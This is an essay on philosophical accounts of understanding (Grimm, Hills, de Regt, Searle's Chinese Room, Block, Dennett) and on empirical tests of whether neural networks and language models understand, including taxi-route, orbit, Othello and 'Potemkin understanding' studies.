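A reader could go through all 76,000 lines of the shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis, agree that each one follows, and still not see why the theorem is true. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, says that with any proof, a person may accept every step without *grasping* how the theorem depends on them.

Grimm also describes a 1991 Volkswagen whose gauges have all gone dead. A mechanic tells the owner that the cause is a bad ignition switch. The owner has excellent reason to believe this, but can't see how a switch could have that effect. Following the philosopher James Woodward, Grimm suggests that grasping is the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The mechanic could probably say what else would stop working if the switch failed in some other way. The owner can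 say only that the gauges would work if the switch did, which shows a little understanding.

The philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities involved. Suppose *q* is the reason why *p*. In the case of the red-sky saying, *p* is that fair weather follows a red sunset in the North Atlantic, and *q* is that a red sunset means high pressure to the west, where the weather comes from. Someone who understands why *p* can, at least to some extent,

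1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*,
2. explain why *p* in their own words,
3. conclude that *p* on learning that *q*,
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar but changed case,
5. give *q* as the explanation on learning that *p*, and
6. give the matching explanation in the changed case.

A changed case might be a sea where the weather comes from the east. A sailor who understands the saying can work out that a red sunrise is the good sign there, but one who has only memorised the explanation might get stuck. The fourth and sixth abilities are therefore the hardest to fake. Requiring the second ability may be too strict, since a mechanic might be able to repair an unfamiliar engine but be hopeless at explaining how.

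### Understanding with a false theory

In *Scientific understanding*, the philosopher of science Henk de Regt identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how something will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the scientists who use it, but it does not have to be true. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Which theories are intelligible can change as scientists learn new skills.

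Under the ideal gas law, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. Anyone with the formula can calculate that heating a sealed tank of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%. Someone who pictures the gas as tiny moving particles can tell without calculating that the pressure will rise, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often.

The law is not strictly true, because it ignores the forces between molecules. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that such idealisations give understanding even though they misrepresent the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that she compares them to a paint sample in a hardware shop, which can show customers what jonquil yellow is like even if its own shade is slightly different. Michael Strevens thinks idealisations help by showing which factors make no difference. By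 setting the long-range forces between molecules to zero, the law shows that they do not matter in explaining why a gas's pressure rises when its volume shrinks.

Strevens's account seems better at explaining when a falsehood is harmless. The forces between molecules matter when steam condenses, and a gas that obeyed the ideal law exactly would never turn into a liquid. A student who took the law as the whole truth would misunderstand condensation. Understanding through an idealisation seems to require some grasp of its bounds.

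### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding is not a kind of knowledge, because it can come about by luck. In his example, someone reads an accurate history of how the Comanches came to dominate the southern plains of North America. Most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of them. Kvanvig says she does not know the facts she read, since she was lucky to get the truth. But he thinks she understands why the Comanches dominated the plains, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together.

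Grimm replies with cases in which luck seems to undermine understanding too. In one, the CIA slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping a table and knocking over a vase. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. Albert has the right cause and effect, but it would be odd to say he understands why the vase fell, because he could just as easily have hallucinated a cat.

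Grimm also distinguishes two kinds of lucky reader. One relies on an author who made everything up and happened to be right. The other relies on a careful author but could easily have picked a bad book. Pritchard and Hills make a similar distinction but draw a different conclusion.

| Source of a true explanation | Kvanvig | Pritchard and Hills | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author who invented it and happened to be right | Understanding without knowledge | Neither | Neither |
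| A careful author, when most other sources are wrong | Understanding without knowledge | Understanding without knowledge | Both or neither, depending on the details |

Grimm supports his verdict on the careful author with a case from John Hawthorne. Six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria, and only one of the books is right. When people are asked which child knows the capital, they tend to name the one whose book said Vienna. They are less willing to do so if the books' author got the answer from a Ouija board, or if the child has just believed 20 other books full of lies. Grimm thinks our willingness to say that someone understands varies in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on whether people think understanding is compatible with luck have had mixed results, so this argument is not decisive.

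Another reason to separate knowledge from understanding is that someone can know what caused a change without understanding it. In Bradford Skow's example, someone knows that acid turned a strip of litmus paper red but has no idea how, and so does not understand the change. Others reply that people understand why their eyes are watering when they know they are chopping onions, even if they know nothing about the chemistry. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is simply knowing a correct explanation.

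Grimm's own solution is that some beliefs are richer than others. A child who accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 on a teacher's word knows it, but someone who sees that it must be true knows it in a different way. Grimm thinks understanding is likewise knowledge that includes grasping. If so, the Volkswagen's owner knows the cause of the fault, and the mechanic has a richer knowledge of the same fact. Kvanvig could accept everything Grimm says about grasping and still disagree with him about luck. That disagreement matters for an AI system mainly if its training text was unreliable but happened to be right on some subject.

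Linda Zagzebski distinguishes understanding from knowledge on the grounds that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. If she were right, a system with no grasp of its own reliability could not understand anything. In Grimm's counterexample, a person finds a warm, unplugged refrigerator and thinks they understand why it stopped. It actually stopped because of a short circuit, and someone then unplugged it for fear of fire. The person would feel the same if unplugging it had been the cause. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how bicycle pedals or helicopters work when they don't. Feeling that one understands is therefore weak evidence that one does, and there is no obvious reason why people who do understand something must be able to tell that they do.

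### Babylonian forecasters and Greek theorists

In *The Fabric of the Heavens*, their history of astronomy and dynamics, Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield compare the Babylonians with the Greeks. According to a summary in a Science 2.0 blog post, the Babylonians made excellent predictions from careful records and arithmetic but could not explain why the predictions worked. The Greeks were obsessed with explanation but for a long time predicted relatively badly. Toulmin and Goodfield attribute the difference partly to politics. Babylonian astronomers worked in a large, stable empire that needed calendars and omens and kept its archives. The Greek cities were independent, had no such records, and had to make sense of conflicting myths from their neighbours.

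Babylonian scribes used a cycle of 223 lunar months, or about 18 years, after which eclipses recur in nearly the same pattern. Ancient writers credit Anaxagoras, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, with explaining that the Moon goes dark when the Earth blocks the Sun's light. That explanation does not show which month the next eclipse will come.

By Goldman's standard, a scribe who used the cycle knew when to expect an eclipse, because his method was reliable. Anaxagoras did not know when to expect one, but he understood, at least roughly, why the Moon goes dark. So a person can know when an eclipse will happen without understanding why, or the reverse.

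The Moon's path across the sky is tilted by about five degrees to the Sun's, so the Moon usually passes above or below the Earth's shadow. Someone who knew about the tilt and had Anaxagoras's explanation could work out that without the tilt, there would be a lunar eclipse at every full moon. The scribe could not work this out from his records, because they covered only the sky as it is.

Most Greek astronomers believed that the Sun circled the Earth. They could still explain eclipses, which depend only on the Sun, Earth and Moon lining up. But their mistake did affect their explanation of why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, which happens partly because the Earth is moving. Greek theorists could therefore understand eclipses while misunderstanding the planets, even though they used the same model of the heavens for both.

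On de Regt's account, the Babylonians might have understood eclipses, because a scribe who knew that eclipses are usually possible six months apart, and occasionally five, could see roughly when to expect the next one without doing the full calculation. Whether this is enough depends on whether his arithmetic was a theory of anything. Rochberg (2018) says that the Babylonian schemes do not clearly refer to things that exist, whereas modern scientific models usually do, but that the astronomers did reason by modelling. Rochberg (2024), in *Astronomy, Ṭupšarrūtu, and Knowledge in the Cuneiform World*, criticises historians who treat Greek science as the model for all science, which is a fair warning against calling the Babylonians ignorant. But the scribes could not have said what an eclipse would be like in a differently arranged sky, whatever they understood about the patterns in their records.

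### The Chinese Room

With enough records, a scribe might have been able to answer most questions people asked. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle described a case of perfect answers that, he argued, involved no understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows an English rulebook that tells him which characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker.

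The rulebook is a computer program, and Searle is doing by hand what a computer would do. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran the right program would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the right program.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument does not depend on the details of the program or the language, so Searle concludes that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. He accepts that a machine can understand, and thinks the brain is a machine that does, because of its biology.

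The *systems reply* rejects the first premise. Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer. If anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system of Searle, rulebook and notes. Similarly, English speakers understand English even though no single brain cell does.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his ignorance would show only in English. He could write a sensible reply if asked in Chinese what the last question was about, but would have no idea if asked in English. A defender of the systems reply can say that his head now contains two sets of abilities, and that he can report on only one of them. Searle's lack of any sense of understanding Chinese therefore doesn't settle the question, though this doesn't prove that the Chinese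 set amounts to understanding. Keil's bicycle riders have the opposite problem, since they feel they understand when they don't.

Searle later argued more generally that programs work only on the form of symbols, that understanding involves their meaning, and that form alone is never enough for meaning. The dispute is about the last claim. It seems right for a single character on a slip of paper, but it is less clear for a system that can choose its next character only by tracking how thousands of things depend on one another.

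The story also makes the work sound much easier than it would be. A language model with 100 billion internal numbers needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce that token. It is hard to trust anyone's intuition about whether such a process would amount to understanding.

### A machine that looks everything up

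The American philosopher Ned Block proposed a simpler machine in 1981. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation lasting up to, say, an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line.

Block's machine would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, whatever anyone typed. But it only looks up its replies, and all the intelligence in them came from the programmers. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, not just on how it behaves or would behave in every possible conversation. The systems reply doesn't help here, because hardly anyone believes that a list and a search procedure together understand the list's contents.

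One reply is that nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Suppose a short conversation has 200 words, and at each point only ten words would make sense. There are then 10²⁰⁰ conversations to store, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any real system that talks sensibly about whatever comes up must do something other than look up whole conversations.

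Block can accept that his machine is impossible to build, because his claim is about what intelligence is, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. But its impossibility makes behaviour much better evidence of intelligence in practice. The strength of that evidence depends on the range of questions. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers has at most a million entries, which any laptop could hold. A table for two 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries. A system that correctly adds whichever 20-digit numbers the tester picks must therefore be using some method of adding.

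Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply this to AI. They point out that language models memorise some text word for word, but can store only a limited amount and also produce text that was not in their training data. Language models are therefore not literally Block's machine. A more careful sceptic says that the models fill in the gaps between memorised examples and fail on cases unlike anything they have seen. Pointing to the size of Block's table does not rebut this view, because shortcuts take little room. For example, a network that answers "gull" whenever it detects the sea needs only one rule.

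Millière and Buckner treat a system's success or failure on a test as evidence about its competence that further findings can overturn. A system can succeed by relying on a superficial pattern, or fail because of a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. They recommend new questions that rule out such patterns, and experiments on the system's internal workings.

### Comprehension built from competences

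A pocket calculator adds 20-digit numbers by a proper method, but few people would say that it understands addition. Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" describes it well. But he also thought that comprehension is made of competences, and the argument for this is that it is hard to see what else it could be made of.

Understanding must ultimately come from how parts work together when none of them understands anything, as with brain cells. If it always required a part that already understood, that part would need an understanding part of its own, and so on forever. Understanding probably also comes in degrees, since there is no reason to expect one last ability to suddenly turn the rest into understanding.

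We could imagine adding parts to the calculator that detect when a user has probably typed an extra zero, work out which sum a shopper needs, explain carrying to a child who keeps getting it wrong, and adapt the method to counting in twelves. At some point it becomes hard to say what the machine lacks. Hills similarly lists what is involved in understanding why something is so, and every item on the list is a competence.

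Searle could accept that brain cells understand nothing and still deny that any collection of competences is enough. A pile of bricks can become a house, but he thinks a program is more like a pile of descriptions of bricks, which can't. This objection depends on his claim that form is never enough for meaning. Without that claim, Dennett's view seems more natural, although it leaves open which competences matter and how many are enough. Block's machine is a problem for anyone who answers those questions by counting correct replies, because it would score as high as a person even though its only competence is looking things up.

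### What each account would have us test

Suppose someone wants to find out whether a system understands eclipses. The accounts suggest different tests.

| Account | What to test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Whether its beliefs on the subject are true and it connects them correctly | Do its explanations of eclipses and of the Moon's phases agree? |
| Grimm | Whether it can answer what-if questions, and whether its sources are reliable | What if the Moon's path were not tilted? |
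| Hills | Whether it can follow and give explanations, and adapt them to changed cases | Why might one of Jupiter's moons go dark? |
| De Regt | Whether it can see a theory's consequences without exact calculation | Would an eclipse last longer if the Moon moved more slowly? |
| Elgin | Whether it can use an idealisation that is not strictly true | What does a diagram with a sharp-edged shadow show about eclipses? |
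| Searle | Whether it has whatever in the brain produces meaning | None, since correct answers prove nothing |
| Block | How it produces its answers | Does it work out where the shadow falls, or look up a stored reply? |
| Dennett | Whether it has many competences that work together | Can it find and explain the mistake in someone else's forecast? |

Strevens's point about idealisations suggests a further question for the Elgin test, which is whether a system knows where an idealisation becomes inaccurate. In a simple diagram of a lunar eclipse, the Earth blocks all the sunlight, so the Moon should go black. In a real eclipse the Moon often turns dull red, because the Earth's atmosphere bends some light into the shadow. A system that can explain the colour knows where the diagram is inaccurate.

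Most of these tests need questions that are new to the system, since a system trained on a lot of text could have memorised the answers to all the examples in the table. Searle's account is the only one that researchers have no way to test, because he never specified which features of the brain produce meaning.

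## Do tests show that AI systems understand?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to find routes between intersections in Manhattan, including pairs the networks had never seen, and then tested whether they had learned the city's map. Manhattan has about 4,600 intersections, which makes some 21 million pairs of starting points and destinations. A network that finds routes between unseen pairs cannot be looking up stored routes.

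### Taxi routes without a street map

Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as "north, east, east". The networks learned to predict the next turn and never received a map. One learned from the shortest routes between places where real taxi rides began and ended, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets. On new pairs of places, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The turn that each network rated most probable was legal nearly 100% of the time.

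Legal moves are weak evidence of a map, though. In a variant of the game Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues tested the networks on pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same final destination. Anyone with a map would realise that the same onward routes are open in both cases. The shortest-route network treated the two cases alike only 10% of the time, and the random-walk network 50%. The test is strict, since one mismatch among 30 onward routes counts as a failure. But when the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct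 routes with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

They also forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
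| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network can direct people to their destination only if nobody takes a wrong turn. The random-walk network handles wrong turns far better, which is odd if its map is as bad as the drawing suggests.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's internal numbers at least 90% of the time. The network also uses this map. When they edited those numbers to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination, the network chose the move that would have been right from the new position in 93% of trials, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection.

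The network makes mistakes because it sometimes fails to track the taxi's position. Its internal patterns for different intersections overlap, and the pattern for the taxi's current position weakens when the taxi has travelled a long way and is still far from its destination. Another intersection's pattern can then become dominant, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, but success on a hard version of the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%.

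That explanation does not apply to the shortest-route network, where the same method could reliably locate the taxi at only 12.7% of intersections. An earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues identified the right intersection for 91% of test examples, so the network contains some information about the taxi's location. But it contains little about how the streets connect. A probe for the next intersection after a given turn was right 23.5% of the time, against 89.2% for the random-walk network. The shortest-route network did represent the direction of the destination fairly accurately.

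The two networks looked equally competent on ordinary rides, but the one trained on more varied journeys had learned the map, as we would expect from the theorems of Richens and his co-authors.

### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which states that the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The law also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

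They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new ones were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. They then gave it some true values of the gravitational force and trained it further to predict the rest, which it did badly. A program that searches for formulas fitted a law to the model's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all wrong, and three of them left out distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

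Unlike this network, large language models have been trained on text about Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force on it at ten of those points, and asked for the missing values. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. A physicist could have solved the problem by noticing that each value times the squared distance from the sun gives the same number. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem not to have recognised that it applied here. The experiment was small, covering only five solar systems, and it tested models from 2025.

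In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the orbit network's failure partly on how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and an untrained network has no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are adjacent. Even after training, the orbit network's internal layout of space was distorted, so it was unlikely to calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some random noise during training to make the networks robust.

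What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, a network represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

The second result is less impressive than it looks. If a planet was at **r**₀ one step ago and is at **r**₁ now, its next position is roughly

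2**r**₁ − **r**₀ + **a**(Δ*t*)²,

where Δ*t* is the length of a step and **a** is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that predicts well from two positions has to calculate something very close to the force, because nothing else is missing. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether their network could use the force in a new task, which was where the earlier one failed.

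The networks that used more past points made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training a network to predict orbits rewards it for fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. The Babylonian astronomers had much the same incentive, since predicting the date of an eclipse didn't require knowing about the Earth's shadow.

### What an Othello network keeps track of

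Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied networks that had learned only from lists of Othello moves, without seeing a board or being given the rules. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and a probe could read the state of the board from their internal numbers. Learning to predict moves had apparently taught them about the board as well.

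Li's original tests gave similar scores to a network trained on championship games and one trained on artificially generated games, but later tests found large differences between them. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues checked whether each network treated two openings alike if they led to the same board. The network trained on artificial games passed 98% of the time and the championship network almost never. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, 97% of the artificial-game network's games stayed entirely legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's. Championship games may be a poor way to learn the rules, as shortest routes are a poor way to learn a city, because good players avoid most possible positions.

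In 2025 Vafa and colleagues took networks that predicted Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. Many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This suggests the networks had tracked only as much of the board as they needed to predict a legal move. They had still learned a good deal about it. When trained to identify which colour had more discs, a network that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

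The taxi network is another reason for caution. It represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, yet it can still tell nearly all of them apart. The similarity even helps the network, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn will usually still be legal. So a system that groups situations by what it can do in them may still have a full map.

### Do large language models have the same gaps?

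Networks trained only on turns, orbits or moves may be a poor guide to large language models, which learn from text on almost every subject. Researchers use small networks because they can specify exactly what there is to learn, which nobody can do for a chatbot.

Seating puzzles are simple enough to allow the same kind of test on a language model. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved every puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave it about three people in three seats. The researchers then gave it pairs of differently worded clue sets that allowed the same arrangements, and asked which further statements could be true. All five of its answers matched across a pair only 21% of the time. A model that understood the puzzles but got one answer in six wrong at random would score about 20%, so the result may reflect random errors rather than a lack of understanding.

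*TempoBench* (2025) finds that leading models are better at simulating how a system will behave than at identifying what caused a given outcome. They got 75% to 96% of the steps right in the simulations. When asked for causes, models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the true ones, but roughly half of what they listed was irrelevant. Reasoning models listed fewer irrelevant factors but missed about half of the true causes. They used more than 20,000 tokens per question and seemed to be trying out alternatives one by one.

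*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether large models understand the concepts they can explain. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to fill in a missing line, it chose a word that did not rhyme, then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme. The paper names this pattern after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them.

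Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the endless possible ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and will also define the form wrongly. A few well-chosen questions can therefore show whether a person understands. The researchers call such a set of questions a *keystone*. If a machine can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may answer the whole keystone correctly and still not understand the concept.

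In one test, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | About 28% |
| Generate | Write a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
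| Edit | Complete this haiku | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is 0.55, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

In another test, the models produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged their own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, whereas a person who had learned the wrong definition would still be consistent. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time, so language models need not be this inconsistent.

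People can also define things they cannot do. Many readers could explain iambic pentameter but not write a sonnet in it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give people the test. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, the writer regrets this but doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. The doubt seems justified for spotting a slant rhyme, but less clearly so for inventing a game. For psychological biases, the test used experts' opinions of Reddit posts as the right answers, and disagreeing with an expert does not always mean misunderstanding the concept.

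All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models. The rates are therefore good evidence that a correct definition did not guarantee understanding in those seven models, but weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6. A test of newer models would still need to ask for more than definitions. A definition is the easiest part of a concept to learn from text, so a test that asks for nothing else will overrate how well a system understands the concept.

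### From memorised answers to a procedure

One researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. Before the break, the network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but by the end of the run it was also solving new problems. Researchers now call this change *grokking*, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein science fiction novel. It is usually abrupt and comes long after the network has got all its training examples right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the network typically becomes simpler at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule.

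Clock arithmetic gives an example of such a rule. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. A network could store all 144 such sums, or it could treat each number as a rotation and add the angles. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic with more hours than a real clock have learned to use rotations. A network that does this can work out a sum without having seen it before.

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it by what a model connects.

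1. **Conceptual understanding** connects the many appearances of one thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, researchers at Anthropic found an internal pattern that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it appeared by name, by description, in another language or in a picture. It was strongest only for that bridge. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge.
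2. **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of how things change. The Othello network trained on artificial games and the random-walk taxi network are good candidates, since each follows a changing situation.
3. **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. The clearest evidence comes from grokking.

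There is less evidence for the items near the top of the list. Researchers have found millions of patterns like the one for the bridge in a large commercial model, but the best examples of a rule replacing memorised answers come from small networks trained on a single task. A philosopher who agrees with Searle could reject the whole scheme, because it assumes that the right internal organisation is enough for understanding.

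Beckmann and Queloz also find that the higher tiers do not replace the lower ones. One model may recite a passage word for word, follow a crude rule of thumb and apply a general procedure, sometimes all in the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two routes to the sum of 36 and 59 are a mild case. People mix methods too, since someone who has learned to multiply also remembers that seven eights are 56. But users can't tell from a right answer which mechanism produced it, and the rule of thumb may fail on the next question. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a model understands clock arithmetic, or rhyme, than whether it understands in general.

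Researchers who look inside a model still have to interpret what they find. Depending on the settings, the same tool may find one pattern for a concept or split it into several finer ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as there is none for an organism, which biologists study as organs, cells or molecules. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether a model has exactly one concept of the bridge, though there is still a definite answer to whether changing a pattern changes the model's behaviour.

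Williams and colleagues also warn against treating behaviour as inferior evidence. How a system fails can indicate how it works. Tests with forced detours distinguished the two taxi networks two years before anyone found the map inside one of them, although only the later study could explain the remaining errors.

### What new problems add

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that nobody had solved before, including the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved it under Levent Alpöge's guidance, and the Lean community certified the proof. Neither stored answers nor blind trial and error can explain this, even with a computer to check each attempt. If a proof has 100 steps and each step has ten plausible continuations, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs to try. Something in the system must have guided the search towards the few that work.

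A sceptic can reply that the shortest-route taxi network also solved new problems. It found the best possible route for 97% of the pairs of places it was tested on, none of which it had been shown before, but it failed after a wrong turn. The new problems were of a familiar kind, so the patterns it had learned were enough. This reply is much weaker for a famous open problem, on which the known methods had already failed. Finding a long proof also involves many mistakes, and a system that could not recover from them would never finish.

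Scientific problems test this recovery more openly, because the system has to run experiments and deal with the results. *EurekaBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents can discover new scientific insights, includes extracts from their logs. In a task on how the human brain processes language, Claude Fable 5.1 had seen a weaker response when a passage was read a second time. Claude then tried one paragraph three times in a row, followed by a new one, and the response to the second reading was three times as strong as to the first. This contradicted the obvious explanation for the earlier result, that the brain responds less to what it has just heard.

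In the log, Claude withdrew the first explanation and attributed the earlier result to when the passage came in the recording. It advised the next researcher always to compare a passage with a control at the same point in time. This is close to the hardest items on Hills's list, because Claude had to replace an explanation that fitted the first case with one that also fitted a changed case. It also identified a limit of its own method. But the extract appears as an example of good work, and a few good examples do not show how often the agents reason this well.

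*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a system can do much of this reasoning without understanding. Children learn many ways of reasoning by copying adults before they see why those ways work, and language models may have done the same. On this view, such reasoning remains brittle and prone to errors of common sense. This prediction can be tested. If models keep solving harder and less familiar problems while making fewer odd mistakes, it will be difficult to say what the missing understanding would have added.

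*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas, but not with human-like understanding, because they have no body, do not keep learning as they are used and lack a stable internal state. None of these missing features is among Hills's six abilities. A model without a body may well understand less about riding a bicycle, but it is hard to see how a body would improve its understanding of prime numbers.

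Researchers can test mathematical understanding without a theory of consciousness. Someone who understands a proof can usually say which step would fail if one of the assumptions were dropped, and whether a weaker result would still hold. Researchers could remove an assumption from a theorem that a model has just proved, ask the model those two questions, and have a computer check the weaker result.
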